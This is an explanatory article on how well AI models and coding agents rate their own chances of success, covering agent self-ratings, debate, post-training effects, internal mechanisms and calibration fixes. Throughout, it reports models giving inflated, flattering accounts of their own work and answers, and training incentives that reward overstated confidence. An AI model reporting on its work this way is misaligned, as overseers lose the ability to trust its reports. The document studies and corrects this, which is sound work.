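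Unlike a trivia question, a task doesn't come with an answer key, so the prompt must state what counts as success. Otherwise a rating of 80% has no definite meaning, because the same work can pass under one rule and fail under another. Kaddour and colleagues count a software fix as successful if it passes the benchmark's tests, but a company may care more about whether an engineer accepts it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked agents for the chance of succeeding within 70 tool calls.

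The prompt also has to specify what the percentage refers to. Yang and colleagues asked agents to list the requirements they would meet and to rate the chance that the list was exactly right. An agent that correctly expects to fail can answer 95% to that question, but it should give a very low number if asked for its chance of success.

### Ratings at five points in a coding task

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines across four files on average. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 35%, 22% and 27% of them, respectively. A separate agent built on the same model rated each agent's work. The rating agents could read files but could not edit anything or see test results.

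Before the work, the rating agent saw the task and the code. During the work, it saw the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the attempt's steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch (the set of changes to the code), already applied. A second prompt for the finished patch told the agent to look for bugs before rating it. Each cell below gives the mean rating, then the AUROC.

| When the agent gave the rating | GPT-5.2-Codex (35% solved) | Gemini 3 Pro (22% solved) | Claude Opus 4.5 (27% solved) |
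| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the work | 70%, 0.62 | 99%, 0.53 | 64%, 0.64 |
| At 25% of the steps | 67%, 0.53 | 87%, 0.49 | 58%, 0.62 |
| At 50% | 63%, 0.51 | 80%, 0.64 | 37%, 0.52 |
| At 75% | 47%, 0.53 | 67%, 0.64 | 17%, 0.52 |
| After, ordinary review | 73%, 0.58 | 77%, 0.51 | 61%, 0.55 |
| After, search for bugs | 61%, 0.55 | 62%, 0.57 | 47%, 0.64 |

Gemini solved 22% of the tasks but, after an ordinary review, rated its chance of success at 77%. Its ratings before the work were even further off, averaging 99%, so they could barely distinguish harder tasks from easier ones. Across all models and methods, 62% of the ratings for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while 11% of the ratings for successful attempts were below 30%.

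Ratings made before the work separated successes from failures a little better than ordinary reviews did for all three models, even though the reviewing agent could examine a finished patch. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from how hard the task was. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the rating agent gave a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, which was getting an internal setting's name right without an outside reference. The agent that reviewed the patch found the logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

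The statistical support for this pattern is weak. GPT's AUROC was 0.62 before the work (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 afterwards (0.46 to 0.70). These intervals overlap, as do Claude's, and none of the three differences is significant. All three point the same way, but if timing made no difference, three independent comparisons would still all favour the early ratings one time in eight. These comparisons weren't independent either, because all three models faced the same 100 tasks.

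Ratings during the work fell steadily, which Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". Confidence dropped in 97% of Claude's attempts and 71% of GPT's, but it dropped about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones, and Claude's fell slightly more in the successful ones. Stopping Claude's attempts when its confidence fell would have ended some that were going to succeed. Claude's average confidence then rose from 17% at the three-quarter mark to 61% for the finished patch. Part of that jump may come from the prompts, since the one used during the work included an instruction to look for signs of confusion.

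### Whether early ratings are better in general

Other experiments don't show a consistent advantage for early ratings. Barkan and colleagues asked ten OpenAI and Claude models for a rating after every tool call on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, the reverse of Claude Opus 4.5's decline. For four of the ten models, ratings after the work distinguished successes from failures significantly better than ratings at the first step. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, in the middle of its session, whereas Kaddour and colleagues showed the record to a fresh agent. Neither experiment isolates the effect of that choice.

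In the household tasks, rating after the task helped more clearly. All eight models judged the outcome more accurately and had lower calibration error after the task than before it. Discrimination improved for only five of the eight, but it was good at both points, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.87 before the task and 0.69 to 0.86 after it. An agent can usually see whether a key is on the table, but it is much harder to see whether a patch handles every case, which may be why finished work was more misleading in the coding experiment.

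Small models' ratings of their own chances may say little about whether they will succeed, at any stage of a task. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters rated its chances at every step in three text-based environments. The ratings had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.58, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Training on the outcomes of past attempts raised the AUROC to between 0.68 and 0.85.

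The best reason to ask before the work is that only then can the rating prevent an attempt that would fail. Kaddour and colleagues' results don't justify dropping the review at the end.

### Reviewing by searching for bugs

In an ordinary review, an agent is asked whether a patch is correct and tends to list the patch's good points. Kaddour and colleagues instead told the agent to find problems. One patch, which failed, was supposed to make a new identifier appear in the search results of Open Library, an online book catalogue. The ordinary reviewer saw a small, sensible addition and stated 85% confidence in it. The reviewer told to find problems followed the data further, found that a later function would leave the new field out of the results, and stated 25% confidence.

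Searching for bugs lowered the calibration error for every model, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also cost more, at $0.52 per patch compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review, because the agent took about 23 steps instead of 13.

Part of the gain is only a general lowering of the ratings. When most attempts fail, any prompt that makes an agent gloomier improves calibration. Kaddour and colleagues checked for this by comparing the drop on patches that passed with the drop on patches that failed:

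| Model | Drop on patches that passed | Drop on patches that failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

After searching for bugs, GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its ratings for good and bad patches alike, so the search added no information about which patches were bad. A statistical correction of its ordinary ratings reduced the calibration error to 0.01 without a search, though such a correction can't improve the ranking of patches. Gemini and Claude lowered their ratings more for bad patches than for good ones, but with 100 tasks neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09). A search for bugs is reasonable to try with these two models. With GPT-5.2-Codex, it is worthwhile only if a human reviewer can use the list of suspected bugs.

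A rating from a second company's model is not much of a safeguard either. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the work began about whether an attempt would succeed, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, and Gemini also rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. GPT solved more tasks overall, so the ratings may reflect the quality of its patches rather than favouritism.

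### Devin's green, yellow and red ratings

Cognition's commercial coding agent, Devin, has shown ratings of this kind since May 2025, as green, yellow or red. The announcement of a new version, *Devin 2.1* (2025), lists ratings at the start of a session, after Devin has made a plan, and whenever it answers a question about the code, but doesn't list one for the finished work.

According to Cognition's documentation, a green rating means Devin can handle a ticket (a written request for a change) alone, yellow means it has specific questions, and red means the ticket is best given to a human engineer. If the rating is below green, Devin asks clarifying questions, and the user's answers can raise the rating. Devin also waits for approval when it is unsure of its plan, and otherwise goes ahead. A team can have it rate a whole list of tickets without starting on any of them. A team can also have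 a green rating start the work automatically, so that a person no longer makes that decision.

As evidence that the ratings work, Cognition reports that green ones had "twice the likelihood of a merged PR compared to 🔴". A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it means accepting it into the codebase. Cognition doesn't give the two merge rates, and a ratio without them leaves a lot open. Suppose half the tasks are green and half are red:

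| Merge rate, green | Merge rate, red | AUROC | Green tasks that fail to merge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 40% | 0.71 | 1 in 5 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.60 | 4 in 5 |

Both rows are consistent with the company's figure. In the first, a team might reasonably let work on green tickets start automatically, but in the second, most of that work would be wasted.

Cognition also leaves out the number of sessions, the share of tasks in each colour, the merge rate for yellow and which of a session's several ratings it counted. And if green mostly marks one-line fixes, a team may learn little from the rating that it couldn't learn from the length of the ticket.

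The ratings can also influence the outcome that Cognition measured. A yellow or red rating prompts questions, and the answers may save a task that would have failed. Users may abandon red sessions early or read green ones less carefully before merging them. A merge also shows only that someone accepted the change, which is weaker evidence that the change works than a passing test. A fairer check would lock in the rating at the start, run a random sample of tasks of every colour to the end, and have people who can't see the colour judge the results.

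### What discussion between agents does to ratings

Some systems have several agents discuss a problem before settling on an answer. If discussion exposes weak arguments, confidence in wrong positions should fall. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested this with 60 debates among ten models on six policy questions. After each of three speeches, both debaters privately rated their chance of winning.

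Only one side of a debate can win, so the two sides' ratings of their own chance of winning should average 50%. They averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches, 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at 75% or higher. Differences in skill between the models can't explain the high averages, because they would cancel out. When models debated copies of themselves, the average still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt stated that their chance was exactly 50%, they started at 50.0% and still ended at 57.1%.

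The debaters rated their chances of winning, not of being right, and they were arguing for assigned positions. The timing may also have contributed to the rise in ratings. Each debater gave its rating after writing its own speech but before seeing the opponent's speech for that round, so its latest argument had not yet been answered.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, gave groups of three to seven agents questions with known answers and had each group work towards a shared answer. The agents ran on open models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters. They answered alone in the first round, then saw each other's answers, explanations and confidence ratings in up to four more rounds. By the final round, confidence had risen by 5.5 points in groups that ended up right and by 10.5 points in groups that ended up wrong.

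Groups that were right finished with an average confidence of 93.1%, and groups that were wrong with 89.3%. Subtracting the rises during discussion gives starting averages of about 87.6% and 78.9%, if all the averages cover the same discussions. The gap between right and wrong groups would then have shrunk from nearly nine points to under four. Some of this is a ceiling effect, since ratings that start near 90% can't rise far. Whatever the cause, a smaller gap makes it harder to tell from the final ratings which groups are right.

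Immediate agreement within a group was a better sign of a correct answer than the group's final confidence. Groups whose agents agreed in the first round, before seeing each other's answers, were right 82% of the time, compared with 46% for groups that needed more rounds, probably in part because those groups had the harder questions. A system of this kind should therefore store the first, independent ratings and the number of rounds. Pitre and colleagues advise against using stated confidence alone to decide which agent to trust or when to stop.

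Training may make confidence passed between agents more useful. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained one agent to hand over its answer with a probability attached and another to take that probability into account. Accuracy and calibration both improved. But the probability comes from the model's internal scores for two marker tokens, so the result doesn't carry over to a percentage that an untrained agent writes in its report.

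### Whether agents act on their ratings

An agent that rates its confidence at 30% should check its work or ask for help. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether low confidence changes the behavior of seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In a betting test, models first gave their confidence that some future event would happen. In a separate step they saw a market's odds and placed a bet, with an instruction to bet in line with their beliefs. Suppose a model puts an event at p = 70% and the market price implies m = 60%. To make the most money on average, it should stake everything on "yes". If it has logarithmic utility, a standard way to model caution about large losses, it should stake a smaller share of its money:

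```
share to stake = (p − m) / (1 − m) = (0.70 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 25%
```

The model should bet on "yes" either way. No model picked the side that matched its confidence more than 79% of the time in any version of the test, and the GPT models picked the opposite side more often than not. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly on a fair coin, so the arithmetic wasn't the obstacle. A model might have moved its estimate towards the market's after seeing the odds, but that would only shrink the bet, not reverse it.

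In a search test, the models answered trivia questions and gave their confidence. They then got the same questions with a search tool that they were to use only if unsure. Most models searched more when their confidence was lower, but the link was moderate, and for Mistral's stated confidence it was close to zero.

Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong and recorded which answers the models abandoned. Models kept high-confidence answers somewhat more often. This part of the study measured confidence from token probabilities and repeated sampling, so it doesn't show whether models' stated ratings predict which answers they keep.

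A model's calibration was a poor predictor of how consistently it behaved. The rank correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17 across the tests, compared with 0.51 between task accuracy and consistency, though both figures are rough because there were only seven models. Asking three open models to end their first answer with a percentage confidence made them more consistent when challenged. On a scale from −1 to 1, their consistency with their confidence rose by 0.19 when confidence was measured by repeated sampling, but by only 0.01 when it was measured by token probabilities.

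Barkan and colleagues got a more favourable result. They offered each model nine coding jobs in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The model estimated its chance of success on each job, then accepted or declined. A model that is indifferent to risk should accept whenever it puts its chance above 50%. The models' decisions fitted their estimates well once the analysis allowed for some risk aversion. However, the models lost money because their estimates were too high. Some of them became more selective after failures.

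The two studies may conflict because Barkan and colleagues asked for the rating and the decision together, while Pal and colleagues collected them in separate conversations. An agent may be more consistent if it has to state its confidence at the moment it decides. It is still safer to have ordinary software compare the rating with a threshold and stop the agent, because software can do this every time.

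### A rating procedure for a coding agent

The procedure below combines the early rating with the search for bugs.

1. Write the success rule first, for example "all tests pass and an engineer merges the change without edits within 14 days". Put the same words in every rating prompt.

2. Before the work, give the ticket and read-only access to a fresh copy of the agent:

```
Task: {ticket}
You may read the code but not change or run it.
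Success means: {success rule}, within {number} steps.
Name the most likely cause of failure. Then give the chance,
from 0 to 100, that an agent like you will succeed.
```

3. During the work, ask after the plan and then after every 20 steps or so. Percentages of the total, as in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, are only possible afterwards, because nobody knows in advance how long an attempt will be. Store these ratings, but don't stop an attempt because of a fall until past results show that falls predict failure.

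4. After the work, give the patch to another fresh copy that hasn't seen the earlier ratings:

```
Task: {ticket}
Patch: {changes}
Look for bugs, missed cases and unmet requirements. List each
one with its file and line. Then give the chance, from 0 to 100,
that the patch meets this rule: {success rule}.
```

5. Let software outside the agent apply the thresholds, such as "below 40 before the work, ask the user for more detail".

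6. Send a random sample of highly rated patches to full human review, and don't show the reviewers the rating. If people check only the low-rated work, nobody will find out how often the high ratings are wrong.

The log needs the model version, the full prompts and the raw replies, as for single answers. For an agent it should also contain:

- the success rule, the step limit and the tools available
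- every rating with its time, its step number and whether the working agent or a fresh copy gave it
- what the rating agent could see, including any ratings or answers from other agents
- the causes of failure and the bugs it named
- what each rating triggered, such as a question, a pause or an automatic start, and what the user did next
- the outcome under the success rule, who or what judged it, and whether the judge had seen the rating
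- attempts that someone abandoned, with the reason
- the type and size of the task, and the cost of the work and of each rating.

A hundred tasks are enough to show whether an agent is badly overconfident, as they were for Kaddour and colleagues, but too few to show which moment or prompt gives the best discrimination. Their widest reported confidence interval extends about 0.15 either side of the AUROC, and halving it would take roughly four times as many tasks.

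## Why stated confidence runs above accuracy and how to correct it

The leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 subject experts, gives a calibration error next to most of its accuracy scores. Each model answers every question and states its confidence. The error is a root mean square, where ECE uses a plain average:

```
RMS calibration error = square root of
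    sum over bins b of (n_b / N) × (accuracy_b − mean confidence_b)²
```

Squaring gives big gaps extra weight, so this figure is never below the ECE for the same bins. The first models tested, in early 2025, got fewer than 10% of the questions right and had calibration errors above 80 points. By autumn 2026, the top entry got 54.8% right, with a calibration error of 39 points.

Much of that improvement may come from better answers rather than more cautious ratings. A model that rated every answer at 100% would have an error roughly equal to its share of wrong answers, which shrinks as the model gets more questions right. The last column below gives that figure for five models released by May 2026 and since overtaken by newer ones.

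| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if every rating were 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |

Gemini's confidence ratings were hardly better calibrated than if it had stated 100% every time. A smaller gap between confidence and accuracy is possible on questions this hard, since the second entry on the leaderboard got 46.5% right with a calibration error of only 20.

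The test probably exaggerates the gap for ordinary work, because its organisers accepted only questions that leading models of the time failed, and many of these mislead models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) used more ordinary material. Six models answered each of 41 questions about synthetic finance and insurance files three times. The study tested them both with only the relevant documents and with a full folder to search. Most of the models also took a quiz on reading charts. The averages below for the document questions combine Sánchez's figures for each confidence band.

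| Model and task | Mean stated confidence | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-sol, charts | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, relevant documents | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, full folder | 97.7% | 78.9% |
| Fable 5, charts | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Fable 5, relevant documents | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Fable 5, full folder | 88.2% | 80.5% |

Each model's average confidence varied by at most four points across the three tasks, while its accuracy fell by 17 or 18 points. GPT-5.6-sol was well calibrated on the charts but 19 points overconfident on the full folder. Fable 5 was underconfident on the charts and overconfident on the folder. A single overconfidence figure for a model therefore depends heavily on how hard the questions were.

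The document figures are rough because the grading program marked some correct answers wrong for using an unlisted date format or company name, which inflates the gap between confidence and accuracy. By the program's marking, 72% of the six models' wrong answers in the full folder had confidence ratings of 80 or more, compared with about 50% by Sánchez's provisional corrected marking.

Stated confidence can also be too low. In a conversational experiment from *Not One Belief* (2026), it averaged 0.28 when 59% of the answers were right. After a user tried to persuade the model, it averaged 0.10, and 44% of the answers were right. The expected calibration error improved from 0.50 to 0.38, but average confidence was still about 0.3 below accuracy. The usual remedy of lowering every rating would have widened this gap.

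### Training that rewards assured answers

Developers build a chat model in two stages. They first train a base model to predict text, then adapt it to follow instructions and hold conversations, a stage known as post-training. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after this second stage. They used four-choice exam questions and measured confidence in all four options, so three quarters of the rated answers were wrong. These are averages over the six models:

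| Version of the model | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated percentage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| After post-training, plain prompt | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| After post-training, chat format | 0.22 | 0.61 |

Post-training tripled the error of the token probabilities while raising accuracy by about four points. The chat format (the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's) added a little more error. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that post-training is the root of the problem, which seems right for token probabilities. But the base models' stated percentages already had an error of 0.39, so post-training made an existing problem worse. Xiong and colleagues suggested that models copy the way people express certainty. This could explain the earlier error, since people who write "I'm 95% sure" have rarely counted how often they are right. The base models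 may also have rated their confidence badly because they hadn't been trained to follow such requests.

Post-training raises stated confidence. In Miao and Ungar's steering experiments, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave average confidence ratings of 19% to 52% before any intervention, depending on the experiment, while the chat version averaged 88%. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B averaged 59% to 67%, and its chat version also averaged 88%.

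The most direct explanation is that language models learn to sound sure from reward models, programs that score their replies in place of human judges during post-training. Leng and colleagues, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models tend to give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not they are correct.

Another explanation, from Kalai and colleagues, is that training and benchmarks reward answering over admitting ignorance. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with chance q of being right earns q on average, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. If a wrong answer cost c points, guessing would pay only when

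```
q − (1 − q)c > 0,   that is,   q > c / (1 + c)
```

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 75%. Marking incentives explain why models answer when they should abstain, but they don't explain why a model states 95% confidence, because the usual marking ignores stated confidence. Comparing base and chat models can't separate the two explanations, since it measures the effect of post-training as a whole.

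### Leniency towards the model's own answers

A model may also rate an answer higher because the answer appears as its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this by placing the same answer either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message, then asking how likely the answer was to be right. Stated percentages averaged 18 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, and ratings in words, converted to numbers, averaged 27 points higher. The percentage gap varied widely between models; it was 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points in Qwen3 30B.

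This suggests a cheap correction for anyone who already asks for the rating in a second call. The answer goes into a fresh conversation as if a user had proposed it:

```
Question: {question}
I think the answer is: {answer}

How likely is it that this answer is right?
Reply with one whole number from 0 to 100.
```

Presenting answers this way lowered the ECE of stated percentages by 0.18 on average. But most of the rated options were wrong, so almost any change that lowered the ratings would have improved both calibration and the Brier score. Before adopting the prompt, a developer should check that ratings fall more for wrong answers than for right ones. If they fall equally, a simple numerical correction achieves the same result without a special prompt.

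### When the rating forms

Researchers study models' internals to find out what produces the stated confidence. A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and the values it computes along the way are called activations. Researchers can change the activations at one position in the text and see whether the stated confidence changes.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, did this mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. Their prompt contained a question, the model's own answer, a line break, instructions for rating the answer, and a final colon, after which the model gave its rating. The model might assess the answer only at the colon, by looking back at the question and answer, or it might assess the answer at the line break, before the text asks for a rating, and retrieve the result later.

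Most of the evidence favours retrieval. Adding a "high confidence" pattern to the activations at the line break raised the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. The same intervention worked best in layers 30 to 35 at the colon, and had no effect at the token just after the line break. Copying line-break activations from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating lowered the second question's rating, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Copying from another highly rated question did not have this effect.

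Finally, the team blocked attention from the colon to other parts of the prompt. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did, while blocking the line break changed about 21%. The line-break effect appeared only with a very short prompt and disappeared with a longer one, probably because the information could reach the colon through the instructions in between. Kumaran and colleagues call retrieval the dominant route but leave room for others.

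They also asked what the stored signal contains. Token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, whereas activations at the line break explained 38%. The team infers that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, and not only how probable its words were. Even if it does, its ratings aren't necessarily more accurate. They separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 for average token probability.

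### Separate signals for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar trace the failure to the step where a model turns its internal signal into a stated number. They sampled each question 50 times to measure the share of correct answers, then looked for a direction in the model's activations that predicted this share. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, one direction tracked the share of correct answers with a correlation of 0.80, even though the prompt did not mention confidence. Another direction predicted the confidence the model stated. The cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.04 in every layer, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle and −1 means opposite directions.

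Two signals can be at right angles and still be correlated, just as height and weight have separate axes on a chart even though tall people tend to be heavier. Miao and Ungar's correction, which builds on this result, is better evidence that the model fails to use the accuracy signal when it states its confidence. Their program reads that signal while the model answers, then adjusts the activations in a separate run so that the stated rating matches it. They report that this improved calibration four- to sevenfold.

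Asking Qwen to answer a question and rate its confidence in the same request also changed how its internal directions for confidence and accuracy were related. When it only rated its chance of answering correctly, the two directions partly agreed, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When it did both, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. These extremes come from different layers of one 7-billion-parameter base model, so the drop at any single layer may be smaller.

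### Components that raise the rating

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched for the parts of a model that produce high confidence ratings for wrong answers. Two chat models, each with 3 billion parameters, answered questions from three factual sets and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. The team then replaced each wrong answer with the correct one, changing nothing else in the prompt, and traced which connections inside the model changed its preference for high numbers over low ones.

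Removing fewer than 0.6% of the connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. The parts involved were mainly in the middle and later layers, and were largely the same for all three question sets. Shifting the activations of ten components while the model rated its answers cut the ECE of Qwen2.5 3B from 0.49 to 0.11 on questions about lesser-known facts. For Llama 3.2 3B, replacing the ten activations with a fixed average cut it from 0.57 to 0.018.

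The Llama result is less impressive when judged by Brier score. The stronger intervention reached an ECE of 0.018 with a Brier score of 0.161, while a gentler one had a higher ECE, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146. The answers were the same in both cases, so the stronger intervention most likely made the confidence ratings more uniform, which reduced the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers.

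The team's choice of examples raises a related doubt. It traced the components using wrong answers that the model rated much higher than the correct answers substituted for them, though both appeared as the model's own reply. The components may therefore carry a general signal of how well an answer fits what the model has learned. That signal would be misleading when the model has learned something false and useful the rest of the time.

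### Where these accounts agree and conflict

In all three studies of model internals, the confidence rating was partly separate from the answer. Each team could change activations to raise or lower the rating without changing the answer. They also found that activations contain information the stated number doesn't fully convey, which is consistent with Cacioli's probe of Gemma 3 4B.

Kumaran and colleagues describe a model's stated confidence as the product of sophisticated self-evaluation, while Miao and Ungar describe it as largely detached from accuracy. The models they studied differ in size and training. An AUROC of 0.71 is compatible with a milder version of both views, in which Gemma evaluates its answer but the evaluation is only moderately related to whether the answer is right.

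The accounts also differ on where the error arises. If post-training only shifts ratings up the scale, the shift can be undone afterwards with arithmetic. If the model holds a false belief, its internal evaluation of the answer will also be high, and rescaling cannot distinguish that answer from correct ones. Both probably happen, since average ratings are much higher in chat versions than in base versions, and models prefer some wrong answers to the truth.

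None of the models in these studies of internal mechanisms had more than 27 billion parameters. The mechanisms may differ in the largest commercial systems, whose weights outside researchers can't inspect.

### Mapping ratings to observed accuracy

The simplest correction leaves the model alone. Someone marks a few hundred answers, finds the accuracy at each rating, and replaces later ratings with those figures. Suppose 200 marked answers look like this:

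| Stated rating | Answers | Right | Corrected rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| 95% | 100 | 65 | 65% |
| 90% | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| 80% | 10 | 2 | 20% |

The model's average rating is 95% and its accuracy is 65%. On these 200 answers the correction lowers the ECE from 0.30 to 0 and the Brier score from 0.306 to 0.207. AUROC stays the same because the order of the ratings doesn't change.

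The zero is partly an illusion, since the same answers supplied both the correction and the test. With 65 right out of 100, the true accuracy at that rating could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 74%. With 2 right out of 10, it could be anywhere from 6% to 51%. A smooth curve handles small groups better because it has only two numbers to estimate:

```
ln(corrected / (1 − corrected)) = a + b × ln(rating / (1 − rating))
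```

A rating of 100% would make the right-hand side infinite, so it first has to be lowered to, say, 99%. The best fit to the table is then about a = −1.44 and b = 0.65, which turns the four ratings into 82%, 62%, 50% and 37%. The smallest group's figure moves most, towards the pattern of the others. With any method, the score worth reporting is the one on marked answers not used in the fitting.

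A map also holds only for the kind of work it came from. On Sánchez's charts, GPT-5.6-sol stated 98% confidence and was right 97% of the time, so it needed no correction. Applying the same map to the full folder of documents would have left the model 19 points overconfident. A model update can also make a map inaccurate. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), which included Claude Sonnet 5, limits its conclusions to the recorded model versions because an update can change both the answers and their calibration.

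Once ratings have been adjusted with such a map, a low ECE is not evidence of good discrimination. In tests by Ghosh and colleagues, calibrated ratings had a lower ECE than agreement between answers but only half the resolution.

### Comparing the rating with ratings of invented alternatives

A model that is 95% confident that Canberra is Australia's capital should be no more than 5% confident that Sydney is. Models that judge each claim separately often break this rule. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had the chat version of Gemma 3 27B rate each of the four exam options separately, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.68. Only one option in four is right, so if nearly all of that error is overconfidence, the average rating was about 93%. The ratings for a typical question's four options would then add up to roughly 370%.

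DINCO, short for distractor-normalised coherence, turns this flaw into a correction. Wang and Stengel-Eskin introduced it in 2025, in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*. The model invents plausible alternatives to its answer and rates each in a separate call, so that it can't see that they compete. In simplified form, the corrected figure is the answer's share of the total:

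```
corrected confidence = rating of the answer
                       / (rating of the answer + sum of ratings of alternatives)
```

If the model rates Canberra at 95%, Sydney at 15% and Melbourne at 5%, the corrected confidence in Canberra is 95/115, or 83%. On an obscure question, it might rate its answer at 90% and three invented alternatives at 85%, 80% and 75%. The corrected confidence is then 90/330, or 27%, much lower because the model rated the invented alternatives almost as highly as its own answer.

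Unlike mapping ratings to accuracy, this correction can change how answers rank by confidence and so improve discrimination. It also doesn't require answers marked right or wrong. The prompt that spreads 100% over several answers has a similar aim, but there the model sees all the options together and the instructions require its ratings to total 100%. The full DINCO method also considers how well repeated answers agree.

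The alternatives have to be distinct and plausible. Including both "Sydney" and "Sydney, New South Wales" would count the same answer twice, while an absurd suggestion adds nothing to the total. Each alternative also requires another model call. The method can't correct an error the model is confident in. If the model rates Sydney at 95% and Canberra at 5%, the corrected confidence in Sydney is still 95%.

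### Training with a proper scoring rule

Training can include a score for the model's stated confidence. Under the Brier score, if an answer has probability q of being right and the model states confidence p, the average penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p = q. If the true probability is 70%, stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, and stating 95% gives 0.27.

The choice of score matters. Suppose the cost were the plain distance between the rating and the outcome:

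```
expected cost = q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q)
```

This is a straight line in p, and for any q above 50% it slopes downwards, so it is lowest at p = 1. At q = 70%, the expected penalty is 0.42 for an honest rating and 0.30 for a rating of 100%, so training on that score would teach a model to overstate its confidence.

ConfTuner, which Li, Xiong and colleagues published in 2025, applies the Brier score to the words a model writes. Before it states a rating, the model assigns a probability w_k to each possible number k from 0 to 100. The training cost averages the squared error over all of them:

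```
cost = sum over k of w_k × (k/100 − y)²        y = 1 if right, 0 if wrong

expected cost = sum over k of w_k × (k/100 − q)² + q(1 − q)
```

The expected loss is lowest when the model puts all the weight on the number nearest to 100q. The trainer only needs to mark each answer right or wrong, whereas Lin and colleagues first had to calculate GPT-3's accuracy on each type of question to use as the target.

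If training changes the answers as well, the Brier score alone creates a bad incentive. With honest ratings the expected cost is q(1 − q), which is zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong. A model could get a perfect score by writing nonsense and rating it 0%. Adding a point for each right answer removes that option:

```
expected reward = q − (p − q)² − q(1 − q) = q² − (p − q)²
```

The best rating is still p = q, where q is the chance of being right. The reward is then q², so giving the best answer also raises the reward.

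These formulas describe the ideal result of training. They don't guarantee that a model can work out q for a question unlike those it trained on.

### What trained confidence tracks on unfamiliar subjects

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tested that. They trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. For each question, accuracy was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The models also had a consistency score, which ignores the answer key and measures how concentrated the probabilities are:

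```
consistency = 1 − H / ln(M)        H = −sum over options of p × ln(p)
```

M is the number of options. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. Confidence that tracks consistency will be high in both cases.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on subjects left out of the training. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the first comes from numbers the models wrote and the second from a probe of their activations before they answered. The result therefore concerns what a model can learn about its own accuracy, and a model trained to write percentages might do worse.

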